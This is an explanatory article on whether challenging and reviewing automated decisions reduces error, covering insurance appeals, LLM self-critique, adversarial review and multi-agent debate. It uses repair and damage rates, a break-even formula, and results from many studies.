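# Does challenging and revising automated decisions reduce error?

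## What it means to challenge an automated decision

An automated decision is a verdict, answer or action that a software system produces, such as refusing a loan or approving a change to a computer program. Challenging one means arguing that it is wrong, either before it becomes final or on appeal, so that someone reviews it and confirms or changes it. People have long challenged the decisions of officials and companies in this way, and software can now challenge decisions too. Engineers and lawyers use much the same words for rather different procedures.

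In an invented example, a health insurer's software denies a claim for an eleventh session of physiotherapy because the policy pays for ten a year. The patient objects that the limit does not apply after an operation. A clerk checks the policy and finds that sessions within 90 days of surgery do not count towards the ten, so the clerk asks the hospital for the discharge letter to confirm the date of the operation. The insurer reverses the denial and pays if the session took place within those 90 days, and otherwise upholds the denial.

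The procedure has four steps. The software makes a *decision*. Someone raises a *challenge*, an argument that this particular decision is wrong. Someone then *searches for counter-evidence*, information against the decision that others can check without taking the challenger's word for it. Finally, the insurer changes the decision (*revision*) or confirms it (*validation*). The patient's objection is only a challenge, while a discharge letter with the right date on it is counter-evidence. An objection can sound equally confident with or without such a letter.

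How much evidence a challenger needs depends on whether it is meant to start a review or reverse the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) call these the triggering standard and the overturn standard. The patient's mention of an operation, together with the clause, would be enough to trigger a review, but overturning the denial takes the letter. Huang and Grote define contestability by the triggering standard, so a person can contest a decision if they have information that shows a serious possibility of error. They also point out that the person affected has to find the error, and that the institution may prefer that nobody finds it.

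More has to happen before a member of the public can challenge a decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists the steps, based on 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The person must learn that a decision exists and that they can contest it, get enough of an explanation to decide whether to contest it, and have a clear way to reach the reviewer. The review ends in a new decision, which the person may be able to contest in turn until no further review is available. Only a couple of the submissions considered contesting a decision within an AI system or by using another one. A software reviewer doesn't need to be notified or find a way to request a review, because its operator gives it the decision.

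Challenging a decision differs from what Huang and Grote call recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. The insurer would be offering recourse if it told the patient to wait until January, when the yearly count restarts. Recourse treats the denial as correct and aims at a future decision, so it doesn't correct any error in the denial.

### Models, prompts, agents and benchmarks

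Many of the software challengers in current research are language models, which are programs that have learned from a large amount of text to do language tasks such as writing or summarising. A prompt is the input to a language model, such as "Does this policy cover this claim?" followed by the policy and the claim. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with little or no human supervision and can use tools. It might open files, search the web or hand part of the job to another agent. A benchmark is a standardised test, usually a fixed set of tasks, that researchers use to score and compare systems. These definitions follow the glossary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

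The same glossary distinguishes a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components. The insurer's system might include a language model, a database of policies and a screen for the clerk, and a wrong denial can start in any of them. The model may have misread the clause, or nobody may have loaded the discharge letter. In the second case, the model reasoned well from an incomplete file, and rereading that file would not have corrected the denial.

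By default, a language model keeps no memory between sessions. It works from its training and its current input, so whoever designs a review can control exactly what text the reviewing model receives.

### Procedures that resemble a challenge

In self-critique, a model looks for faults in its own output and revises it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the same model generates, criticises and revises without help from search, tools, people or other models. The insurer's software could notice this way that it had misread the policy, but it could not find out the date of the operation.

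Adversarial review assigns a separate reviewer to find faults in a decision before anyone accepts it. Qiu and Gill's *Adversarial Review* (2026) applies this to computer code. A main agent writes the code, a reviewer agent assesses it, and a critic agent audits that assessment before the main agent changes the code. The prompts in the later version of the protocol distinguish a challenge from counter-evidence by requiring a critic that disagrees to state whether it can cite code that contradicts the reviewer or only has a concern. If it only has a concern, the reviewer must find code that settles the point.

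In multi-agent debate, every participant both challenges the others' answers and revises its own. Several separately running copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise over several rounds. Each copy receives arguments from the others, which may or may not point to anything a third party could check.

Red-teaming tests a system rather than contesting a single decision. Its working definition in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) is structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, typically in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. A red team at the insurer would feed the software hundreds of made-up claims and might find that it never applies the surgery clause. Patients would get no money from that finding until someone repaired the software and reopened the old claims.

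An appeal comes from the person the decision affects. The US government's page *How to appeal an insurance company decision* describes two kinds of appeal in American health insurance. A patient can ask the insurer to review its own denial, which is an internal appeal, and can also take the case to an independent third party for external review. According to the companion page, *External Review*, the third party either upholds the denial or decides for the patient, and the insurer must by law accept the decision.

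| Procedure | Who challenges | What new information enters | Who has the last word | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step challenge | Anyone: a patient, a clerk, another program | Counter-evidence, if the search finds any | Whoever has the power to confirm or change the decision | One decision |
| Self-critique | The model that decided | None | The same model | One decision |
| Adversarial review | A separate reviewer with instructions to find faults | The reviewer's objections, sometimes with checks against documents or code | Often the original decision maker, sometimes a person | One decision |
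| Multi-agent debate | Each model instance, against the others | The other instances' arguments | A judge, a vote or the answer on which the instances settle | One decision |
| Red-teaming | People or programs that try to make the system fail | Failures under test inputs | The developer, who chooses what to fix | The whole system |
| Appeal | The person affected, or a representative | Often documents that the system never had | The original body or an outside reviewer | One past decision |

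Most of the other procedures include some or all of the steps in the four-step challenge. An appeal with a discharge letter attached has all four. Pure self-critique lacks the search for counter-evidence. Debate and adversarial review include that search only if the participants can look things up, so two experiments under the same name can test quite different procedures.

Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a single decision from justifying a model's use on everyone. Experts judge a model on its track record, and developers and the institutions that use it are responsible for showing that it is reliable. A model with an excellent record can still be wrong about one patient. A successful appeal may not fix the fault that caused the denial, so the same fault could affect later claims.

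### Two hard cases

Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, built a system in which one model both drafts and criticises underwriting recommendations, which concern the risks an insurer should take on and at what price. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 first drafts a recommendation as the agent. It then acts as the critic under a different prompt, which tells it to review the draft and the reasoning behind it as a sceptical internal reviewer would, and to check every stated fact against the submission. The agent revises the recommendation once, and a human underwriter then accepts, modifies or overrides it. In one of their worked examples, a restaurant states in its application that it serves no liquor, but the attached menu lists a full bar.

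Roy and Singh call this arrangement "adversarial self-critique", and it partly fits two rows of the table. It has all four steps, because a menu that contradicts an application form is counter-evidence no matter who notices it, even if it was in the file from the start. The pure self-critique that Stav and colleagues study lacks at least one of the steps.

A remaining question is whether a model can count as a separate reviewer of its own work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes three degrees of separation. The model can review in the session where it did the work, with the whole conversation still in its input. It can review in a fresh session that contains the original instructions and the finished product. Or it can be given only the product, with nothing to indicate who made it. Song favours the last arrangement, arguing that the earlier conversation anchors the model's judgement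 and leads it to rationalise its work rather than scrutinise it.

The session seems the best basis for distinguishing self-critique from separate review. A model that rereads its answer in the same session is critiquing itself, while a fresh session with its own prompt is a separate reviewer, though it has the same training and quite possibly misses the same errors. Qiu and Gill's usage is consistent with this, since they call their reviewer independent even though it runs on the same model as their main agent and critic. Roy and Singh's critic is harder to classify because it reads the agent's reasoning along with the draft.

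The other hard case is a second model that receives the same claim and decides it without seeing the denial. This is not a challenge, because the second model has no decision to argue against. If it approves the claim, the insurer has two contradictory decisions and needs a rule for choosing between them. With three or more independent answers, the rule can be a majority vote, which is also called self-consistency when all the answers come from one model. With only two, a disagreement suggests that one is wrong and can prompt the clerk to look for the discharge letter. The second decision then starts the procedure but is only part of it. A second decision can also end a procedure, because Huang and Grote count rerunning the decision among the remedies that a challenger may demand.

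### Two kinds of error, and how to count them

The insurer's software can deny a claim that the policy covers, or approve one that it does not. Wrong denials hurt patients, who then pay for treatment themselves or go without it. The insurer, and eventually its other customers, pay for wrong approvals. Technical papers usually call these errors false positives and false negatives, but "wrongly approved" and "wrongly denied" are less confusing because the meaning of "positive" depends on the task. For Roy and Singh, a false positive is a risky policy that the system would wrongly have accepted. In fraud detection, it is an honest customer flagged for fraud.

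Appeals mostly give an insurer the chance to correct wrong denials, because patients have every reason to contest those, while hardly anyone appeals against a payment they should not have received. Appeals can also add errors, since granting one that deserved to fail turns a correct denial into a wrong approval. An insurer that granted every appeal would leave no wrong denials among the appealed claims, but it could still end up making more mistakes in total.

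Measuring whether challenges reduce error requires a ground truth, an independent standard for scoring each decision as right or wrong. Some tasks have one built in. Stav and colleagues include a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a whole formula is true, and anyone can check the answer mechanically. For other tasks, researchers have to create the standard. Song planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, then counted how many the reviewer found. The weakness of this method is that if a reviewer finds a genuine fault that nobody planted, it counts as a mistake.

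Roy and Singh had experienced underwriters agree on the right outcome for each case, with a senior colleague settling disputes. This is sensible for a task that depends on judgement, but it defines the human process as perfect, so any mistake the experts share becomes part of the standard. Real appeals often lack even this standard. An external reviewer's verdict binds the insurer whether or not it is correct.

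Showing that a review reduces error requires both a ground truth and a comparison with no review on the same cases. If 95 of 100 decisions are right after a review, the review may have helped, done nothing or done harm, depending on how many were right before it. Roy and Singh ran each of their 500 cases through the agent alone and through the agent with its critic. Stav and colleagues use the model's first answer as the baseline and sort cases into four outcomes: wrong then right, right then wrong, right both times, and wrong both times. The error rate falls only if the first outcome is more common than the second.

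Improvement from extra effort can also be mistaken for the effect of a challenge. A second look takes time and computing power, which might have produced an equal improvement if used another way. Song's design partly controls for this by having the model review its work twice in one session, to check whether any advantage of the fresh session comes from the separation or just from looking again.

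## When a review lowers the error rate

Three rates determine whether a review leaves fewer errors than it found. *Base accuracy*, a, is the share of decisions that are right before the review. The *repair rate*, r, is the share of the wrong decisions that the review makes right, and the *damage rate*, d, is the share of the right decisions that it makes wrong. The errors left at the end are the wrong decisions that nobody repaired and the right ones that the review damaged:

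error after review = (1 − a)(1 − r) + a·d

The error rate started at 1 − a, so it has fallen by (1 − a)·r − a·d, which is the repairs minus the damage. That difference is positive only if

r/d > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct decisions for every wrong one. It rises steeply as the decision maker becomes more accurate, because a reviewer then has few errors to fix and many correct decisions to wrongly overturn.

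This is arithmetic, not a theory about models, and it holds for any review where answers are scored by the same standard before and after. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent formula for models that revise their own answers. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) applies the formula to any extra step that can change an answer and derives the break-even condition, which Liu and Meng reached independently.

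The table gives the condition at three base accuracies. Its last three columns show how a repair rate of 40.3% and a damage rate of 4.1% would affect 1,000 decisions.

| Base accuracy | Repair rate must exceed | Wrong decisions repaired | Right decisions damaged | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.08 times the damage rate | 194 | 21 | −173 |
| 95% | 19 times the damage rate | 20 | 38 | +18 |
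| 99% | 99 times the damage rate | 4 | 40 | +36 |

Those two rates come from *BiVerify* (2026), a method for checking and correcting mathematical answers, which repaired 261 of 647 wrong answers and damaged 22 of 543 right ones. Accuracy rose from 46% to 66%. If we assume the same rates for a more accurate decision maker, we can calculate when this review would start to do net harm. It would break even at a base accuracy of r/(r + d), here 91%, where r is the repair rate and d is the damage rate. At 99%, it would more than quadruple the number of errors. At a base accuracy of 95%, even a reviewer that repaired every error would do net harm if it damaged more than 5.3% of right answers.

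Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, made a similar calculation for a correction step that tells the model where its mistake is. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, the step would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower the accuracy of a model that started at 99% to 92.8%. Together the two results imply that the step corrects about 44% of wrong answers and makes about 7% of right answers wrong, so it would add more errors than it removes once base accuracy exceeds roughly 87%.

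A model that spoils fewer of its right answers can therefore still be the one that loses accuracy on review. Yang, Zhang and colleagues asked models to reconsider their answers to school mathematics problems. Llama3-8B-Instruct changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo spoiled only 3.2% of its right answers, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. It corrected wrong answers at 7.5 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones, compared with 5.4 times for Llama. But because GPT-4 Turbo had so few wrong answers to correct, it needed a ratio of 14.6 to break even, while Llama needed 2.4.

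The same effect may explain a pattern in *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions. When five models revised their own answers, they worsened 342 and improved 233. The loss was largest on the easy questions (2.6%) and smallest on the hard ones (1.1%).

### Repair and damage rates are not fixed

The share of wrong answers a reviewer corrects and the share of right answers it spoils can vary with the models involved. Reitich gave one model another model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and had it answer the problems again. Given Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but lost 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When the same procedure was run with the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and lost 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%.

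Errors may also get harder to repair as the decision maker improves. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy repaired 16.7% of its own errors, while the weaker GPT-3.5 and Claude models repaired 26.8% and 29.1% of theirs. A plausible reason is that the errors a strong model still makes are the difficult ones. At 94% accuracy, a review that repairs 16.7% of errors lowers the error rate only if its damage rate is below about 1.1%, so the last two rows of the table above are probably too favorable to the review.

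Low base accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain either. In another of Reitich's experiments, one model chose between two candidate answers to each school mathematics problem. When the problems were grouped by length, this raised accuracy for every group except the longest, those of six sentences or more. These had the lowest base accuracy (54%), but the estimated repair rate was only 4%, against a damage rate of 7.5%. Reitich settled on sentence count after trying six features of the problems, so this result is tentative. Still, an operator whose mix of cases differs from the test set should measure both rates again.

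Measuring how many answers a review repairs and how many it damages requires a record of each decision before and after the review, because totals show only the net change. Reitich cites a published result in which GPT-4's score on 200 problems fell from 191 to 183 after self-correction. That drop could mean that eight correct answers were damaged and no errors were repaired, or that 17 were damaged and all nine errors were repaired. Stav and colleagues report the individual outcomes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell by only half a point even though more than a quarter of the answers had changed.

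A review that damages no right answers in a small sample may still damage some in wider use. Su and Su (2026), in *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback*, tested a filter that passes on an error message from a calculator only if the model seems to have asserted the faulty sum, rather than quoted or retracted it. The filtered messages damaged no right answers in any of four experiments, but the 95% confidence intervals for the damage rate extend to 2.9% in the largest experiment and 10.9% in the smallest. If 95% of answers were right before review, the review would have to repair 55% of the wrong ones to offset damage to 2.9% of the right ones. In the largest experiment, the filtered messages repaired one of 76 wrong answers, while unfiltered messages repaired five and damaged three right answers.

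### When one error costs more than the other

The condition so far treats all errors alike. Suppose the health insurer reviews only its denials, so that any damage takes the form of wrong approvals. If a is the share of denials that are right, the review lowers the total cost of errors when

r/d > a/(1 − a) × (cost of a wrong approval ÷ cost of a wrong denial)

If 95% of denials are right and a wrong denial does ten times as much harm as a wrong approval, the required ratio drops from 19 to 1.9. At the rates in the table, the insurer would correct 20 wrong denials and reverse 38 right ones out of every 1,000 denials, so it would make more mistakes than before but do much less harm. If a wrong approval did ten times as much harm as a wrong denial, as it might for software that approves changes to a hospital's computers, the ratio would have to exceed 190.

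When a review covers approvals as well as denials, the saving has to be calculated separately for each kind of error. The saving on wrong denials is the number the review corrected, minus the number of right approvals it turned into denials, all multiplied by the cost of a wrong denial. The saving on wrong approvals works the same way, and the net saving is the sum of the two minus the cost of the review. Reporting only the change in accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally costly, which is harmless for a mathematics benchmark but a substantive choice for an insurer.

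### From objection to repair

A review repairs a wrong decision only if the reviewer flags it, the decision maker acts on the flag, and the new decision is right. The repair rate is therefore a product:

r = share of wrong decisions flagged × share of those flags acted on × share of those changes that are right

Damage begins with a *false rejection*, an objection to a decision that was right. If there is only one right answer, any change away from it is bound to be wrong, so there is no third factor:

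d = share of right decisions falsely rejected × share of those rejections acted on

A decision maker's *uptake* is how often it acts on an objection. If uptake is the same for good and bad objections, it cancels out of r/d. Higher uptake then increases the size of a review's effect but doesn't change whether the review helps or harms. Uptake affects whether the review helps or harms only if the decision maker can tell good objections from bad ones.

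Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured all three factors for Google's Gemma 3 27B on about 7,200 trivia questions. The model answered, judged whether its answer was correct, and answered again. It flagged about 31% of its wrong answers and changed 97% of those, and about a third of the changes were right. Multiplying these rates gives a repair rate of about 10%, which is low because the model often failed to notice the error or didn't know the right answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, more than this repair rate can explain, because the model also changed 27% of the wrong answers it had judged correct. These made up 328 of the 856 wrong answers it changed. The three factors leave out repairs of this kind, which result from asking the model again rather than from an objection.

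In other systems, the main limit is how often criticism changes the answer. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of organising copies of one model on 4,181 olympiad problems. In a pipeline with a planner, a solver and a reviewer, 86% of the reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error, compared with 64% of warnings in an open discussion among three equals. But useful criticism changed the next answer 33.6% of the time in the pipeline and 93.5% in the discussion, and the discussion solved more problems (89.2% against 85.2%). The two designs also differ in who sees the current answer and who must approve it, so the response to criticism may not explain the whole gap. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each criticism lowered the pipeline's accuracy.

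### Yes-or-no decisions

Changing a wrong yes-or-no decision always corrects it. If denying the physiotherapy claim was a mistake, approving it is correct. An olympiad problem has one right answer and any number of wrong ones, so a solver can recognize that its answer of 42 is wrong and still change it to 40 when the right answer is 38.

Kumaran and colleagues' results fit this. On open trivia questions, about a third of the changes to flagged wrong answers were right. When they repeated the experiment on a task with three possible labels, focusing on the part where the model often revised its answers, 89.6% of such changes were right. With two labels, all of them would be right by definition.

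Every reversal of an approval or denial either repairs an error or creates one. Mathematics results therefore understate how many errors a review could repair among such decisions, other things being equal. But they give no reason to expect less damage, because changing a right answer makes it wrong in both settings.

Suppose the decision maker always follows the reviewer. The reviewer correctly judges whether a decision is right in a share q of cases, equally often for right and wrong decisions. Then r = q and d = 1 − q, so the error after review is (1 − a)(1 − q) + a(1 − q) = 1 − q. This does not depend on the base accuracy a, because the reviewer's judgement has replaced the original one. To improve on software that is right 95% of the time, the reviewer must be right more than 95% of the time. Better information, such as a discharge letter, is one way to reach that accuracy.

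However, a higher repair rate can come with a higher damage rate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models on school mathematics and yes-or-no reading questions. The average repair rate was higher on the yes-or-no questions, 29% against 20%, but the average damage rate was about 10% against 4%, so the ratio of repair to damage was worse. When they told Llama3-8B-Instruct to look for errors in its yes-or-no answers, instead of just asking the question again, repair rose from 30% to 62% and damage from 14% to 45%. By the formula, that lowers accuracy from 62% before any review to about 57%, whereas asking again had raised it to 65%.

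Many real decisions also have more than two possible outcomes. An insurer can pay part of a claim, or the wrong amount, and an underwriter sets a price as well as accepting or refusing an application. In those cases, as in mathematics, a reviewer can correctly identify a wrong decision and the replacement can still be wrong.

### One solver and three reviewers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked the outcome of every objection in a small experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same 100 solutions: Gemini itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems. Each reviewer accepted or rejected each solution without seeing the reference answer, and wrote a critique of those it rejected.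 Gemini then revised each rejected solution once. Because the reviewers saw the same solutions, differences in the results come from the reviewers, apart from some chance in the revisions.

| Outcome | Gemini reviews itself | gpt-oss-20b reviews | Llama-3.1-8B reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, rejected, made right | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong, rejected, replaced by another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
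| Wrong, rejected, left unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong, accepted | 7 | 21 | 46 |
| Right, rejected, made wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, rejected, left unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, accepted | 34 | 51 | 52 |
| **Final accuracy** | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Gemini caught the most errors, rejecting 85% of the wrong solutions, against 56% for gpt-oss-20b and 4% for Llama. It also rejected 35% of the right ones, while gpt-oss-20b rejected 2%. (The discussion of self-critique covers why a model rejects its own right answers.) In one case Gemini rejected the correct answer, 17, by citing an irrelevant theorem about circles, and then changed it to 7. The 12-point gain under gpt-oss-20b is statistically significant, but the 6-point gain from self-review and the difference between the two gains are not.

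When Gemini reviewed its own answers, it flagged 41 of 48 errors. Of those flags, 32 led to changes, and 9 of the changes were right, which gives a repair rate of 19%. When gpt-oss-20b was the reviewer, it flagged only 27 of the 48 errors, but 24 of those flags led to changes and 12 of the changes were right, which gives a repair rate of 25%. The gpt-oss-20b reviews thus led to more repairs despite missing more errors, because a larger share of the changes they prompted were right. However, Tanveer could not establish statistically that gpt-oss-20b's critiques led to better corrections. The evidence for a difference in false rejections is much stronger, since Gemini rejected 17 right answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, and gpt-oss-20b rejected none that Gemini accepted.

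Self-review's false rejections did little damage because the solver mostly ignored them. Gemini acted on 78% of the rejections of wrong answers but only 17% of the rejections of right ones, and all three right answers that it changed became wrong. Tanveer therefore considers a solver that acts on every false rejection. All 18 right answers that were rejected would be lost, against nine repairs, and accuracy would fall to 43%, compared with 52% without review. Even if the nine wrong answers that were flagged but left unchanged had also been corrected, accuracy would have reached only 52%. A low damage rate may thus reflect a solver that ignores false rejections rather than an accurate reviewer, and could disappear with a solver that changes its answers more readily.

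The ranking of the reviewers also depends on the kind of answer. Self-review prompted the solver to change 32 wrong answers. If the same pattern of rejections and changes had occurred on 100 yes-or-no decisions, all 32 changes would have corrected the error, and self-review would have finished at 81%, ahead of gpt-oss-20b at 76%. If the solver had also obeyed every rejection, gpt-oss-20b would have led again, with 78% to self-review's 75%. Real reviewers would not reject yes-or-no decisions in quite the same pattern, but the example shows that a ranking from open-answer mathematics is little guide to how reviewers would rank on approvals and denials.

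Tanveer counted the tokens, or word fragments, that the models read and wrote. Solving a problem without review took 668 tokens on average. Self-review raised the average to 2,207, and review by gpt-oss-20b raised it to 3,511. That is about 25,600 and 23,700 extra tokens, respectively, for each additional right answer. Review by Llama doubled the average to 1,353 and changed nothing. The experiment didn't have Gemini use the same number of tokens on more attempts and take a vote, so it can't show that review was the best use of them.

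Tanveer fairly calls the study a controlled pilot. It covers one solver, one reviewer prompt, one round of revision and one band of difficulty, and limits on free access restricted the choice of models. A rate limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, which were counted as acceptances, so the model may catch more errors than the table shows. All reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of long solutions. Llama behaved differently under an earlier, longer prompt. Because the study tests only one model at each level of ability, it can't separate the effect of ability from that of model family, despite the paper's title.

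The lack of damage under gpt-oss-20b should be treated as cautiously as Su and Su's result. Finding no damage among 52 right answers is compatible with a true damage rate of up to 6.8%. At that rate, and with a repair rate of 25%, the review would break even at a base accuracy of 79% and add errors above that. The review clearly helped a solver that was right about half the time, but this doesn't show that it would help one that was right 95% of the time.

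### When most changes are wrong

In Tanveer's experiment, only two reviewers prompted any changes, and under each of them at least half of the changed answers were wrong. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) found the same on a larger scale, across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and procedure. The procedure was either self-correction or a five-round debate among three copies of a model. When a model changed an answer, the new one was wrong 53% to 94% of the time. They infer that as long as most changed answers are wrong, extra agents, rounds or self-correction passes cannot improve expected accuracy, provided that models revise more than a trivial share of their answers.

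A review can raise accuracy even when most of its changes fail. If it changes ten wrong answers and nine of the new ones are also wrong, accuracy still goes up because one answer is now right. Replacing one wrong answer with another wastes effort and may mislead someone who takes the revision as a sign of care, but only changing a right answer to a wrong one lowers accuracy.

Their own debate results bear this out:

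| Model and test | Accuracy before debate | Changes that were wrong | Net change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, school mathematics | 42.0% | 93.7% | −9.0 |
| GPT-4.1, competition mathematics (AIME) | 36.7% | 84.2% | +8.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 67.4% | 80.3% | −1.2 |
| GPT-4.1, harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 75.9% | 78.7% | −1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 80.2% | 73.1% | +0.4 |
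| GPT-4.1, graduate-level science (GPQA) | 66.4% | 66.9% | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 79.4% | 64.4% | +1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, graduate-level science (GPQA) | 68.6% | 53.5% | +5.4 |

Apart from GPT-4.1 on the competition problems, debates with a smaller share of wrong changes generally did better. GPT-4.1's gain on those problems, 8.5 points, was the largest in the table, even though it had the second-highest share of wrong changes. It began with nearly two-thirds of the problems wrong, so it had many wrong answers to fix and relatively few right ones to lose. Most of the gain, 6.7 points, came in the first exchange of answers, and Nilayam and colleagues think this may be the effect of majority voting.

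To tell whether a review does harm, we need to know how many of the changed answers were originally right. Nilayam and colleagues report that under 2% of them were, which is hard to reconcile with their accuracy results. When GPT-4.1 corrected its own answers to the science questions, it changed 21.65% of them, and 34% of the new answers were right. If nearly all of the changed answers had been wrong at first, accuracy would have risen by about 7 points. It fell by 2 points, from 66.5% to 64.5%. The model must therefore have replaced right answers with wrong ones on about 9% of the questions, which is more than two-fifths of its changes. The scoring program could not read some answers, but these were fewer than 6% of the total, too few to explain the discrepancy. On these figures, the repair rate was about 22% and the damage rate about 14%, a ratio of 1.6. At a base accuracy of 66.5%, the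 ratio must exceed 2.0 for a review to raise accuracy.

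## Self-critique

Self-critique gives a model no new information, so the instruction to review, such as "check your work", must be the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Experimenters can easily break this condition by stopping the revisions as soon as the answer is correct. This protects every right answer from being changed to a wrong one, but it relies on knowledge that nobody has when the system is in real use. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "intrinsic self-correction" for self-critique that meets the condition.

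The argument for self-critique has three premises: checking an answer is easier than producing one, the model has relevant information that its first answer didn't use, and it can distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. If all three were true, the model would detect its wrong answers, replace them with better ones, and keep its right ones.

### Early gains and where they came from

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model draft an answer, write feedback on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, with the largest gains on tasks scored by preference. For example, evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised reply in a conversation to its first one 74.6% of the time. This shows that the rewrites were more appealing, but not that they contained fewer errors. On school mathematics, where answers are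 right or wrong, the gain was between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

One of the objectively scored tasks was to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts. Self-Refine raised ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt had. When they put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without revision, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. The original gain had come from the better instructions in the feedback prompt.

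The experimenters found that self-critique lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round (the drop that Reitich cites) and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, but rose to 89.7% when the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, had also used the correct answers this way when they reported gains.

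Tyen and colleagues, in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, attributed the trouble with self-critique to models' difficulty in finding mistakes. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions, most of them wrong, and asked five models to name the first faulty step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, answering correctly 52.9% of the time.

### Is checking easier than producing?

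For some tasks, checking a solution is plainly easier than finding one. In Stav and colleagues' logic puzzle, which is such a task, self-critique removed about two-thirds of the errors, averaged over five models. DeepSeek V3.1 corrected 68% of its wrong answers and made 0.5% of its right answers wrong. At those rates, self-critique would still help a model that started at 99% accuracy.

Self-critique helps less when checking an answer means solving the problem again. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy it was to verify the answers in each part of a varied reasoning benchmark. Self-critique tended to help more on the parts rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). On parts that called for little verification or reasoning, such as recommending films, the gain was negligible or negative.

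Checks that people find easy may still be hard for a model. In Tyen and colleagues' example of a task to put words in alphabetical order, the model drops "hypochlorite" from the list halfway through, a mistake that comparing two lines reveals. Annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes occurred, but GPT-4 found the right step in at most 44% of the word-sorting solutions. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports a similar weakness with students' mathematics, even when the model is given a reference solution.

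According to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models locate their first error more accurately if they write their reasoning as separate steps instead of continuous text, and larger models do so more often. The paper measures accuracy against the judgement of three other models, so errors that all three miss would not count.

### Does the model know more than its first answer shows?

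To test correction separately from error-finding, Tyen and colleagues gave Google's PaLM 2 the location of its first mistake. The model kept everything before that step, generated a different version of the step and continued from there. It repaired between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. When they picked the step at random, it repaired between 5% and 22%. The model could often do better when given the location of the mistake, although some of the repairs came just from trying again.

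In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave models even less help. Their main test had 709 four-option multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning. After the model had answered, an oracle (a program with access to the correct answers) told it only whether it was right. A model that knew nothing more could rule out its first choice and guess among the other three, which would repair 33.3% of its errors.

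| Model | First answers right | Change after self-critique, in points | Errors repaired when told "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | −0.1 | 16.8% |
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | −0.7 | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | −1.4 | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | −1.4 | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | +0.5 | 41.3% |

Only Claude and DeepSeek-R1 beat guessing. Llama and Mistral did about half as well as a random choice, so they must often have repeated an answer they had just been told was wrong, or switched to another attractive wrong one. The oracle still raised every model's accuracy above what self-critique achieved, by up to 7.4 points. Models told they were correct kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers, which accounted for part of the benefit overall and much of it for the weaker models.

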